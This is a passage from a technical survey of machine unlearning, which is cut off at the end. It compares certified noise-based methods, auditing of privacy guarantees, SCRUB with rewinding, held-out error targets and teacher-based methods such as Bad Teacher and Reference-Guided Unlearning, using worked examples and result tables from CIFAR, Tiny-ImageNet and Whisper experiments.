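Their own method divides the parameter space into orthogonal blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. The noise per parameter stays the same, but with ten equal blocks, the noise vector at each step is about a third as long (1/√10), and training can adjust to it before the next block receives noise. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, so each block gets only a share of the total privacy budget. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method greatly reduced the loss of accuracy.

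The second change replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a limit on the distance that training actually produces. They define Δ(ρ) as the smallest number for which

P(distance between the original and retrained models ≤ Δ(ρ)) ≥ 1 − ρ

when both training runs use matched randomness, such as the same seed. This distance is usually much smaller than 2C₀, so it permits much less noise. It also brings back the model that the developer doesn't have. Measuring Δ(ρ) directly means training pairs of models with and without the forget set, and a developer who has done that for the current request has already retrained.

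Dolgova and Stich make their guarantee conditional on Δ(ρ), which they estimate in their experiments. A developer could measure it for one forget set and reuse the value for later requests, but would have to assume that later forget sets move the model no further than the first did. Clipping makes the guarantee unconditional but badly damages the model, whereas accepting the conditional guarantee keeps the model useful.

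### Matching the noise to the request

Some deletions should need less noise than others, because some examples affected the model less. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, calculate the noise separately for each example. During training, they record how far example i pushes the parameters at each step k:

s_{i,k} = η‖∇ℓ(θ_k; x_i, y_i)‖

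Each time an example is used in training, it pushes the model by the learning rate times the length of the example's gradient. For smooth convex losses with a suitable learning rate, a training step on the same data never moves two models further apart. The distance between the original model and one trained without the example therefore can't exceed N_i, the sum of the example's pushes. The developer can calculate N_i during the original training run and needs to store only one number per example.

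In the basic convex case, the total noise over all the unlearning steps is proportional to N_i. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is about 8.6N_i in each parameter, the same multiple as in the exact Gaussian calculation. Benarroch and colleagues trained simple models on features from DINOv2, an image network they left unchanged, and found that the noise needed for the same guarantee varied by about a factor of ten between examples. A developer who used one noise level for every request would have to use the highest.

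For this kind of model, the method nearly solves the problem of having no retrained model to compare against, since it derives a valid noise level from the training run the developer has already completed. The proof doesn't extend to training a deep network from scratch, because the loss isn't convex and a small change early in training can grow into a large difference later. When training itself is noisy, the results cover only ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large parameters.

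The guarantee is also narrower than usual because it covers one particular request. The noise level depends on the deleted example, so disclosing the level reveals something about that example. Benarroch and colleagues calculate this privacy loss separately.

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, keep the usual guarantee for all requests and base the noise on the retain set instead. Certified methods often borrow their noise levels from differential privacy, which has to hide differences between any two neighbouring datasets. Unlearning has to hide only what the developer removed, because the unlearned model and the retrained reference share the same retain set R. Heinzler and colleagues therefore define retain sensitivity as

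RS(R) = max over Z of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖

where f is the result before noise and Z is any set of up to m examples that the developer might have removed. Using RS(R) as Δ in the Gaussian formula gives a valid guarantee.

They illustrate the saving with the median. Suppose the retain set is the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and all values must lie in that range. Adding one value moves the median by at most 0.5. In the worst dataset, with 51 zeros and 50 hundreds, adding another hundred moves the median from 0 to 50. For ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, noise based on the worst case has a standard deviation of about 606, while noise based on the actual retain set has a standard deviation of about 6.

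The maximum is taken over every possible Z, including ones the developer never had. Heinzler and colleagues explain that noise based on the actual forget set wouldn't meet the standard definition, because a developer who retrained without those examples couldn't know how much noise to add. Per-instance unlearning avoids this objection only by weakening the definition.

Calculating RS(R) for a deep network would mean working out the effect of every possible addition to the training set, which is harder than retraining once. Heinzler and colleagues derive usable limits for better-behaved problems, such as support vector machines and principal component analysis. They leave open how to compute the necessary quantities efficiently without full retraining.

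### Measuring ε from the outside

An auditor can test a claimed ε by trying to detect the forgotten data. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, set aside several batches of examples and choose half of the batches at random. They train a model on the chosen batches plus a fixed retain set, unlearn the chosen batches, and have the auditor guess which batches were chosen. The auditor sees only the unlearned model, but knows the initial parameters and the order of the training data. They repeat this many times.

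With ten batches, there are 252 ways to choose five, so a random guess is completely right 0.4% of the time. If the method satisfies its definition with δ = 0, every choice leads to a model within ε of the same retrained reference, and hence within 2ε of the model from any other choice. The auditor's chance of naming all five batches is then at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 251)

For ε = 0.4, this is 0.9%. An auditor who was right in half of a very large number of runs would show that ε is at least about 2.8. The real test also counts partly correct guesses and lets auditors skip batches they are unsure about.

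Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran the audit on CIFAR-100 and on Shakespeare's text. Two certified methods, model clipping and rewinding to an earlier checkpoint, had very small lower bounds on ε. Uncertified methods, including gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set and a Hessian-based method, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. At ε = 50, the probabilities may differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so these methods had practically no guarantee.

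The high figures are stronger evidence than the low ones, because a high lower bound shows that information remains, while a low one may only mean that the auditor missed it. The main analysis sets δ to 0, although guarantees based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. A model with enough noise to destroy all its knowledge would pass easily, so a developer can't use the audit to choose a noise level without also checking accuracy. Because the audit requires repeated training, it can test a method in the laboratory but not a single deletion from a model that is expensive to train.

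### Choosing noise by a trade-off

A developer can give up the guarantee and choose the noise by weighing forgetting against accuracy. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed a way to do this in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020). Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, restate their objective, the forgetting Lagrangian, as

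(average loss on the retain set) + λ × KL(unlearned models ‖ reference models)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The reference distribution consists of retrained models with noise added. The divergence limits how much information about the forget set an observer could extract from the unlearned model, and the multiplier λ sets how much each unit of that information counts in units of loss.

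A model with one parameter shows how the objective determines the noise. Suppose the loss on the retain set has curvature b near its minimum, so that noise with variance v raises the average loss by bv/2. Before noise, the unlearned parameter differs from the retrained one by a gap whose mean square is s². When both models get noise of variance v, the average divergence between them is s²/(2v). The developer then minimises

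bv/2 + λs²/(2v)

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

b/2 − λs²/(2v²) = 0, so v = s√(λ/b)

The standard deviation of the noise is the square root of v, or (λs²/b)^(1/4). With many parameters, the same calculation adds less noise in directions where the loss curves steeply, because noise does more harm there. This is an advantage over the Gaussian formula, which adds the same amount in every direction. Fisher forgetting methods replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. Damping methods use similar information to decide which parameters to shrink.

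The calculation leaves λ open. With b = 1 and s = 0.1, three values of λ give the following results.

| λ | Standard deviation of noise | Added loss on retain set | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| 2.56 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.031 |

Each row is the best possible trade-off for its own λ, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one row over another. A developer could instead set a maximum divergence and calculate λ from it, but this requires knowing s, the typical distance from the retrained model. s is much the same unknown as Δ in the certified methods.

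Jose and Simeone give the objective a further justification, but it doesn't determine λ either. They prove that the forgetting Lagrangian, plus a correction term, is an upper bound on the unlearned model's average loss on new data. The bound holds with high probability for any positive λ the developer fixes in advance. Because it also concerns performance on new data, the developer can't use it to decide how much forgetting is enough.

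In the formula, the noise grows only with the fourth root of λ, so a λ that is 16 times too large merely doubles the noise. But developers who don't know the right scale can be wrong by much more than that. When Zhang and colleagues ran Fisher forgetting for comparison, they set its constant α to 10⁻⁶ for the MNIST network and 10⁻⁸ for the other two. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy on the forgotten images was 88.0% both before and after, and accuracy on the retain and test sets didn't change either. At this setting the method appears to have done essentially nothing, but a developer who checked only utility would have considered the result perfect.

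### Adding noise to the inputs

Just in Time unlearning, or JiT, adds noise to the images instead of the parameters. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, designed it for developers who no longer have the retain set, only the model and the examples to be forgotten. They assume that a model memorises an example when it can't infer it from others. Small changes to the image should then change the output quickly around a memorised example and hardly affect it around a typical one.

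For each forgotten image x, the method does the following:

1. It makes N copies of the image and adds random noise ξ with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. For each copy, it divides the change in the model's output by the size of the noise, ‖f(x) − f(x + ξ)‖ / ‖ξ‖.
3. It averages the N results to get a loss.
4. It takes a training step with learning rate η to reduce this loss, which makes the output around x smoother.

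If the output is already smooth, the loss is small and the model barely changes. If x is near a decision boundary, smoothing tends to pull the boundary towards x and lower the model's confidence in its answer. In principle, the method could therefore adjust the amount of forgetting to each example without a retrained model. In a two-dimensional demonstration, it produced almost the same boundary as retraining.

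In real networks, the amount of forgetting still depends on σ and η, but a larger σ can mean less forgetting. Foster and colleagues found that raising σ generally reduced forgetting in VGG11, an image classifier. VGG11 is so sensitive to noise that even a little changes its output a lot, and more noise can't change it much further. As σ rises, the top of the fraction in the second step therefore stays about the same while the bottom grows, so the fraction shrinks.

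A 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so the length of the noise is about 55σ. If the outputs are probabilities, those for the original and noisy images can differ by at most √2. The loss is this difference divided by the length of the noise, so it can't exceed about 2.6 at σ = 0.01 or 0.05 at σ = 0.5. For networks that tolerate noise better, Foster and colleagues say that the relationship between σ and performance is often parabolic, so a developer can't assume that performance will steadily rise or fall as σ increases.

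They chose σ and η by an automated search of 250 runs for each type of deletion, using a single class, and applied the result to all the others. They say this is more realistic than tuning for every forget set, because a developer doesn't know future requests. They also say they picked promising values without fitting them closely to the retrained model. The settings differed greatly between networks. For deleting whole classes, the learning rate was 0.0003 for VGG11 and 1.5 for a vision transformer.

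Some of these settings transferred well. VGG11's settings for forgetting whole classes also worked on a dataset of celebrity faces, where accuracy on one forgotten person fell from 93.9% to 1.9%, close to the retrained model's 0%. When the vision transformer had to forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy on them was 98.0%, against 98.8% after retraining. Results were much worse when the same transformer had to forget whole classes of CIFAR-100 or subclasses of CIFAR-20.

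| Forgotten images | Whole class: retrained | Whole class: JiT | Subclass: retrained | Subclass: JiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 0% | 38.7% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Lamp | 0% | 93.9% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Mushroom | 0% | 77.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Rocket | 0% | 51.9% | 22.3% | 0% |

For whole classes, JiT under-forgot every time and left the lamp class almost untouched. A developer could notice this without retraining and increase the strength, because the correct accuracy for a missing class is 0%. For subclasses, JiT over-forgot every time, by as much as 93 points for babies. Foster and colleagues consider over-forgetting the easier problem because a developer can always choose more conservative settings, but the developer first has to know that 0% is the wrong accuracy for that subclass.

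Accuracy on the remaining data reveals only some cases of excessive unlearning. After the transformer forgot babies, this accuracy fell from 95.7% to 87.4%, which would suggest a problem. After it forgot mushrooms, accuracy was still 93.7%, close to the retrained model's 94.6%, even though the unlearned model recognised no mushrooms and the retrained model would have recognised about a quarter of them.

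## Taking the target error from held-out data

A retrained model has never seen the forget set, so it should treat those examples like any other unseen data. Developers who can't retrain often have held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the model never trained on. If some of these are of the same kind as the forgotten examples, the model's error on them can serve as the target. That error should already reflect how much a model can learn about such examples from the retain set, so the developer doesn't need to work this out separately.

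Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (*AMUN*, 2025) checked this premise on CIFAR-10 by removing randomly chosen images and retraining a ResNet-18 on the rest. When they removed 10% of the images, the retrained models classified 94.5% of the forgotten images and 94.3% of the test images correctly. When they removed half, the figures were 92.1% and 91.9%. They also ran RMIA, a recent membership inference attack that is much stronger than the ones in most unlearning papers. In both cases, RMIA ranked a forgotten image above a test image 50% of the time, no better than chance. It ranked a retained image above a test image 64% of the time when 10% of the images were removed and 69% when half were. The main difference between the retained images and the others was that the models were much more confident about the retained ones.

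The premise seems to hold even when the retrained model is inaccurate. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a developer has only a small part of the training data, and retrained models on that part for comparison. On ImageNet, a retrained ResNet-18 correctly classified only 5.7% of the test images and 5.7% of the forgotten ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.0% and 60.4%.

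These forget sets were random samples of the training data, so the ordinary test set already resembled them. Other forget sets need held-out data chosen to resemble them. In the couch experiment, the retrained model's forget error (52.6%) was close to its error on the test set's couches (50.4%) but far above its error on the whole test set (27.9%).

A developer can't measure any of these errors on the retrained model, so they have to measure the held-out error on another model. Much of the difference between the methods below comes from which model they use.

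### SCRUB and rewinding

Kurmanji and colleagues measure the held-out error at the end of an unlearning run that has deliberately gone too far. Their method, SCRUB, starts with a copy of the original model and changes the copy. For an example x, it measures how far the copy's predictions have moved from the original's:

d(x) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the probability that the original model gives to class k, q_k is the copy's probability, and the sum runs over all classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, applied to the predictions for one example. SCRUB then minimises

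α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

The weights α and γ control how much the retain set counts in the objective. The minus sign rewards the copy for diverging from the original on the forget set, and this reward has no upper limit. Suppose there are two classes and the original model gives the right one 95% probability. The divergence is 0 at the start, 0.49 when the copy gives each class 50%, and 2.65 when the copy gives the wrong class 95%. The objective therefore rewards a confident wrong answer more than an uncertain one, even though a model that had never seen the example might well have classified it correctly.

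Minimising all three terms together made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternate between the forget set and the retain set. They train the copy for one pass through the forget set, moving it away from the original, and then for one pass through the retain set, moving it back towards the original and towards the correct labels. After several rounds, they train it for some further passes on the retain set alone to repair remaining damage. Leaving out the retain-set passes hurt performance on the retain set and on new data. They also had to lower the learning rate during the run to control the oscillation.

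For bias removal, a developer can stop there, since the aim is the highest possible forget error. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues add a step that they call rewinding:

1. Collect held-out examples with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only images of class 0, this validation set should too.
2. Run SCRUB and save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, after every epoch.
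3. Measure the last checkpoint's error on the validation set. This is the error target.
4. Go back to the checkpoint whose forget error is closest to the target.

The target error comes from the last checkpoint because that checkpoint has forgotten the most. Any held-out images it still classifies correctly should therefore reflect what it learned from the retain set. The original model would give too low a target if the forget set had helped it to generalise. For example, a classifier trained on 500 couches will recognise new couches better than one trained on 50.

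In an invented example, a developer runs SCRUB for five epochs, and the last checkpoint misclassifies 24% of the validation set.

| Checkpoint | Forget error | Distance from the 24% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 22 points |
| 2 | 9% | 15 points |
| 3 | 21% | 3 points |
| 4 | 38% | 14 points |
| 5 | 55% | 31 points |

The developer keeps the third checkpoint. Without rewinding, they would have deployed the fifth, which gets more than twice as many forgotten examples wrong as it should.

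The table below shows forget errors alongside the attack results for the task in which Kurmanji and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget 100 images. An attack accuracy of 50% is ideal.

| ResNet model | Forget error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 65.3% |
| Retrained | 29.3% ± 2.5 | 54.0% |
| SCRUB | 71.7% ± 0.9 | 78.0% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.3% ± 14.6 | 58.7% |

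Rewinding removed about four-fifths of the attacker's advantage over the retrained model. But the forget error ended up 10 points too low on average and varied widely over the three runs. One likely reason is that SCRUB ran for only five rounds in this setting, so there were few checkpoints to choose from.

This is also the only one of the four settings in their main comparison where they report needing to rewind. Two of the others involved forgetting a whole class, where the highest possible forget error is correct. The fourth repeated the 100-image task with another network, All-CNN. Their detailed results suggest that rewinding made a small difference there, though, lowering the forget error from 33.0% to 26.3%, very close to the retrained model's 26.7%. In further tests, rewinding helped most when the forget set was a small part of its class, because the right forget error is lowest there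 and SCRUB therefore overshoots it furthest.

Rewinding matches retraining less well when the forget set is very small. Kurmanji and colleagues also removed 10 or 20 images of one class from a much larger network trained on CIFAR-100. For 20 images, rewinding lowered the forget error from 29% to 23%, compared with 19.5% after retraining. For 10 images, it lowered the error only from 45% to 40%, compared with 19% after retraining. With only ten images, each one changes the forget error by 10 points, so these figures are noisy even as averages over ten runs.

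### When the held-out error is the wrong target

Rewinding assumes that the developer can find held-out data like the forget set, but people who ask for deletion may not be typical of their class. Suppose a retrained model would misclassify 10% of the typical photographs in a class and 80% of the unusual ones. If 5% of the held-out photographs are unusual, the target error is 13.5%. If half of the forget set is unusual, the correct forget error is 45%, and a developer who hit the target exactly would leave the forget error more than 30 points too low. The target can also be too high, because a retrained model will do better on the forgotten photographs than on the held-out ones if the retain set contains near-copies of the forgotten ones.

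Matching by label, as Kurmanji and colleagues do, can fail even when every example is typical. In CIFAR-20, a model retrained without rockets recognised only about a tenth of them. A validation set with the same label would consist mostly of tanks, tractors and other vehicles that the model still trains on, so its error would be far too low to use as the target. The developer would have to realise that rockets are the relevant group and then find held-out images of them. When one person asks for deletion, the closest match would be other photographs of that person, which the company may not have and may have no right to collect.

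The number of held-out examples matters too. Even a retrained model would not have exactly the same error on two samples of the same kind. If its true error rate is e, the difference between its error on m forgotten examples and on n held-out ones has a standard deviation of

√(e(1 − e)(1/m + 1/n))

With an error rate of 24%, 100 forgotten images and 1,000 held-out ones, the standard error of the difference between the two measured error rates is 4.5 percentage points. In their smallest experiments, Kurmanji and colleagues had 25 forgotten images and 25 validation images per class, which gives a standard error of 12 points at the same error rate. A developer with so little data can tell a forget error of 2% from one of 40%, but not 20% from 30%.

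Another weakness is that the target comes from the checkpoint most likely to be damaged. Pushing a model away from its predictions on some couches can easily make it worse on others, as happened with gradient ascent in the couch experiment. The held-out error then measures the damage as well as the forgetting. In the invented example above, any target above 29.5% would have selected the fourth checkpoint, whose forget error was 38%. Damage that raised the held-out error from 24% to 30% would therefore have nearly doubled the final forget error.

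The usual check on utility might miss such damage. In the 100-image task, SCRUB's error on the whole test set was 17.0%, slightly lower than the retrained model's 17.4%. But each class makes up only a tenth of the test set, so an extra 10 points of error on one class would raise the overall error by 1 point.

The run can also end too early. Kurmanji and colleagues tune SCRUB to protect accuracy on the retain and validation sets, and they warn that it may therefore stop before the forget error is high enough. Rewinding can't fix this because it only returns to earlier checkpoints, which have usually forgotten less.

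Even a correct target error is only an average over the forget set. Suppose a retrained model would misclassify 4% of the easier half and 44% of the harder half, or 24% overall. An unlearned model that misclassifies 24% of each half meets the target, but it is six times as likely as the retrained model to misclassify an easy photograph. An attacker interested in one person's photograph can exploit this difference, so Kurmanji and colleagues also tested SCRUB with a stronger attack that examines each example separately.

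Error rates also ignore how confident the model is. When All-CNN was made to forget 100 face images of one of ten celebrities, the retrained model got only 0.3% of them wrong. SCRUB came close to this with a forget error of 0%, but the original model's was also 0%. The attack, which uses the loss, was right 59.0% of the time on the original model, 57.7% after SCRUB and 52.0% after retraining. SCRUB had evidently changed little, but the error rate didn't reveal this because even the retrained model, which had never seen the images, recognised nearly all of them. Other methods avoid the problem by using held-out data to set targets for the model's full predictions, including its confidence.

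### Scoring each candidate on held-out data

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, measure the forget error and the held-out error on the same model. They wanted to compare unlearning in networks of different widths, from ones too narrow to fit the training data to ones that fit it perfectly. Published settings suited only the standard widths, so they needed a way to tune each method again for every network. For privacy, they choose the settings with the lowest value of

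S_privacy = λ × |Err(forget set) − Err(matched validation set)| + (1 − λ) × Err(whole validation set)

The matched validation set contains the held-out examples from the same classes as the forget set. For bias removal, they minimise

S_bias = −λ × Err(forget set) + (1 − λ) × Err(whole validation set)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much forgetting matters relative to accuracy on new data. Neither formula needs a retrained model. The privacy score also doesn't depend on a damaged final checkpoint, because each candidate's target is computed from that candidate.

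The accuracy term is needed because a ruined model can have nearly equal errors on the forgotten and test images. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a CIFAR-10 classifier without using the retain set. Its accuracy fell to 4.8% on the forgotten images and 5.1% on the test images, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. The gap was only 0.3 points, and RMIA did no better than chance. This model would have scored very well if the privacy score had only its first term.

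Adding the second term means that somebody has to choose λ. Suppose one candidate has a gap of 10 points and a validation error of 16%, while another has a gap of 2 points and a validation error of 20%. Their scores are equal when

10λ + 16(1 − λ) = 2λ + 20(1 − λ), so λ = 1/3

Alon and Dar tried values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for privacy. In this invented case, a developer would select the more accurate model with 0.2 and the more private one with 0.4 or 0.6. The developer can use held-out data to measure the trade-offs of each option, but not to decide which one to prefer.

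The search also takes a lot of computation. For SCRUB, Alon and Dar tried four learning rates, five values of α and five of γ, or 100 combinations, and kept the epoch with the lowest score from each run. Kurmanji and colleagues found SCRUB about 7.4 times as fast as retraining at unlearning 100 CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet. At that speed, 100 runs take as long as more than 13 retrainings. A developer would save computation only by searching once and reusing the settings for many requests, but the forget sets in those requests may need different settings.

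Alon and Dar argue that badly chosen settings can severely degrade a method, but they don't compare tuned results with untuned ones, so it's unknown how much tuning helps. They do show that the tuning objective matters. When they tuned SCRUB and an ascent method similar to NegGrad+ for bias removal, wide networks changed their predictions in a small region around the forgotten images. Tuning for privacy often left those predictions unchanged, which makes sense because retraining often wouldn't change them either.

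Their results also suggest comparing the original model's error on the forget set with its error on matched test images before unlearning. Some of the narrow networks had nearly the same error on both because they had never memorised their training data. These networks needed little change, and unlearning mainly had to avoid making them worse. Wide networks made almost no errors on the forget set and many more on the matched test images, so they had to change much more. The gap between the two errors is therefore a rough guide to how much forgetting is needed, at least as far as error rates can measure it.

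### Fixing the target before unlearning starts

A simpler approach is to set a target in advance and stop when the model reaches it. Shamsian and colleagues do this with OrthoGrad, a form of gradient ascent that first removes the part of each update that would affect a batch of retain examples. When the forget set is a random sample of images, they stop once the model's accuracy on the forget set falls to about the original model's test accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a substitute for comparison with a retrained model.

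The target would be reasonable if accuracy on new data stayed the same during unlearning, but in their experiments it fell. On CIFAR-10, the original model's test accuracy was 82.0%. OrthoGrad brought accuracy on the forgotten images down to 81.2%, within a point of the target, but test accuracy dropped to 73.4%. The model was still nearly 8 points more accurate on the forgotten images than on unseen ones, which suggests under-forgetting and would have shown up in Alon and Dar's privacy score. The gap was over 12 points when the retain images came from a different collection, and between 2 and 3 points on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell less.

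For speech recognition, Shamsian and colleagues used a target error of 75%, which didn't come from held-out data. They tried to make Whisper-Tiny, a small model that turns speech into text, forget one speaker at a time, and stopped when its word error rate on that speaker's recordings reached the target. The word error rate is roughly the percentage of words that the model gets wrong.

They call the exact threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but argue that it hardly matters. In their plots, the error rose sharply near the end of unlearning and typically passed all the reasonable thresholds in a single step. If the error jumps from 20% to 96% between two checkpoints, thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75% all select the same checkpoint. Consistent with this, OrthoGrad's average word error rate on the forgotten recordings was 96%, far above the threshold where it was supposed to stop.

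This is good evidence that a threshold of 70% or 80% would have given much the same model, but it doesn't show that 75% is the right target. Because the jump is sudden, a developer who wanted a word error rate of 30% might find no checkpoint near it. They would need smaller steps or more frequent checkpoints, and the choice of threshold would then matter again.

For privacy, the right target would have been much lower than 75%. Before unlearning, the average word error rate was 11.1% on the recordings to be forgotten, 10.1% on other recordings by the same speakers and 11.1% on the general test set. By the held-out standard, unlearning had nothing to correct, because the original model's error on the forgotten recordings was already similar to its error on unseen ones. The 75% threshold suits a different request, which Shamsian and colleagues also describe, where a person doesn't want the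 system to be able to transcribe their voice and the goal, as with bias removal, is a very high error.

Held-out recordings are still useful for checking whether such a request has succeeded. With one simplified version of OrthoGrad, the word error rate averaged 97% on the forgotten recordings but only 64% on new recordings of the same speakers, with large differences between speakers. For some speakers, the model evidently could no longer transcribe the forgotten recordings but could still transcribe the voice. With the full method, the error on new recordings was 99%, while the error on the general test set rose only from 11.1% to 14.0%.

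## Approximating the retrained model's predictions

A target error specifies how many of the forgotten images a model should get wrong, but not which ones or how confident it should be about each. The retrained model's full prediction for each image would provide this information. For an image of a couch, the prediction might be 50% couch, 30% chair and 20% bed. Developers can't compute these predictions without retraining, so some methods train the original model to match the predictions of a substitute model, called a teacher.

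A target prediction also gives training a place to stop. If q_k is the target probability for class k and p_k is the model's, the usual loss for matching them is the cross-entropy:

−Σ q_k ln p_k

A classifier computes its probabilities from one raw score per class, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the score for class k is p_k − q_k. Training therefore lowers the score when the probability p_k is above the target q_k, raises it when p_k is below q_k, and stops changing it when the two are equal. Gradient ascent on the label "couch" always lowers the couch score, by an amount proportional to 1 − p_couch.

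| Model's probability for "couch" | Push with a 50% target | Push with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 down | 0.05 down |
| 50% | none | 0.50 down |
| 20% | 0.30 up | 0.80 down |

Gradient ascent pushes harder the further it has overshot. Random relabelling does settle, because random labels average out to equal probabilities, but in CIFAR-100 that means 1% for every class, including the right one. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for logistic regression with two classes, training on random labels alone leads on average to even odds for every input, whatever a retrained model would have predicted. Settling is useful only if it happens close to the retrained model's prediction, so the choice of teacher matters a great deal.

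### A teacher that has learned nothing

The crudest teacher is a network with random parameters. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues proposed this "incompetent teacher" in 2023, in a method now known as Bad Teacher. A copy of the original model learns to match the random network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set. The random network has not been trained on any images, so its predictions reflect neither the forget set nor the retain set.

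Mirlach and colleagues tested Bad Teacher on Swin-T, a vision transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. After unlearning a random 1% of the training images, the model classified 63.7% of those images correctly, compared with 61.5% for a retrained model. Its test accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained model's. A developer who tuned towards the correct forget error would have considered this a very good result.

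The membership attack RMIA, however, ranked a forgotten image as more likely than an unseen one to be in the training set only 25% of the time. Chance would be 50%, and an attacker who reversed the ranking would be right 75% of the time. The forgotten images were easy to pick out because Bad Teacher had made the model unusually unsure about them, even where its top answer was still correct.

On CIFAR-10 the mismatch was reversed. The attack did no better than chance after Bad Teacher removed 1% of the images, but forget accuracy was still 99.6%, compared with 94.2% for retraining. *RULER* (2026), which checks unlearning through a model's internal representations, describes a similar mismatch on tabular data. A simplified Bad Teacher passed the checks on the model's outputs, but when 1% of the records were forgotten, it moved the forgotten records further from the retained ones than four other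 approximate methods did.

### Predictions for held-out images

Reference-Guided Unlearning, which Mirlach and colleagues propose, takes its targets from labelled held-out images. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of forgotten images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw held-out images with the same number in each class.
3. Run the original model, with its parameters frozen, on the held-out images and average its predictions. This average is the target q.
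4. Move the current model's prediction for every forgotten image in the batch towards q, and train it on a batch of retained images with their correct labels.

With p(x) for the current model's prediction, the loss is

(1 − w) × (average KL(q ‖ p(x)) on the forgotten batch) + w × (average loss on the retained batch)

The original model was trained on the forget set but not on the held-out images, so its predictions for the held-out images show what it predicts on data outside its training set.

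This target is much less specific than a prediction for each image, because the whole batch shares one q. Suppose a batch contains two cats, a dog and a ship, and the original model is certain about similar held-out images. Then q is 50% cat, 25% dog and 25% ship, and the loss pushes the prediction for the ship towards 50% cat. The experiments used batches of 128. For a random CIFAR-10 batch of that size, q is roughly 10% for every class, which is nearly the prediction that random relabelling would settle on. The difference from a uniform distribution is small for large mixed batches, although Mirlach and colleagues stress that q is not uniform. The retain-set loss and the short training run keep the model from reaching q, so the amount of forgetting still depends on w and the learning rate.

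Their ablations fit this reading. They measured each model's average gap, which is its mean distance from the retrained model in retain, forget and test accuracy and in RMIA score. The gap hardly changed when they took q from the retrained model instead of the original. With 10% of the images forgotten, it was about 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet in both cases. The two models do disagree about individual images, and on Tiny-ImageNet they disagreed 3.9 times as much about forgotten images as about held-out ones. But averaging over a batch removed about 90% of their disagreement on the held-out images.

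Mirlach and colleagues conclude that the original model is a good enough teacher for random deletions, and the evidence supports this. But the same averaging also removes differences between individual forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, about five held-out images worked nearly as well as 4,500, which suggests that the target's content matters little for that dataset. Tiny-ImageNet needed more held-out images. When half of the training images were forgotten, nine held-out images gave a forget accuracy of 33.6%, and 90 gave 48.8%, close to the retrained model's 48.3%.

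The main results are below.

| Data and share forgotten | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: unlearned | Test accuracy: retrained | Test accuracy: unlearned | RMIA score: original | RMIA score: unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 60.1% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 93.8% | 90.6% | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 56.4% | 52.1% |
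| Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 60.9% | 52.3% | 87.8% | 45.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 59.5% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 52.7% | 86.4% | 49.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 45.6% | 79.7% | 47.9% |

In four of these six cases, the method had the smallest average gap of the ten that Mirlach and colleagues compared, and in the other two it had the second smallest. But removing 1% of Tiny-ImageNet should have lowered test accuracy by about 0.3 points, and unlearning lowered it by 9. With 10% removed, the attack did no better than chance, yet the model was still 10.6 points more accurate on the forgotten images than on unseen ones. An attacker who ignored the model's confidence and guessed that an image was a member whenever the model classified it correctly would have been right about 55% of the time.

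The 1% case also shows how much the settings matter. When Mirlach and colleagues fixed w at 0.9 and the learning rate at 0.0005 for their ablations, forget accuracy rose from the 52.9% in the table to 61.6%, almost exactly the retrained model's, but the RMIA score also rose, from 45.1% to 56.1%. A developer with no retrained model couldn't use the RMIA scores to choose between the two models, because this version of RMIA compares each model with four others trained only on the retain set, which requires retraining four times.

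Deleting a class requires a different reference. If the developer wanted to forget ships and used held-out ships, the original model would label them "ship", and training on that target would keep the new model recognising ships. Mirlach and colleagues instead drew held-out images from all classes for these tests. After they removed a whole CIFAR-10 class, the model still recognised 3.4% of the forgotten images on average, when the correct figure was 0%. They suggest this is because the frozen model's predictions still give the removed class some probability. When they removed only half of a class, forget accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 90.6% after retraining.

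### A small teacher trained on similar images

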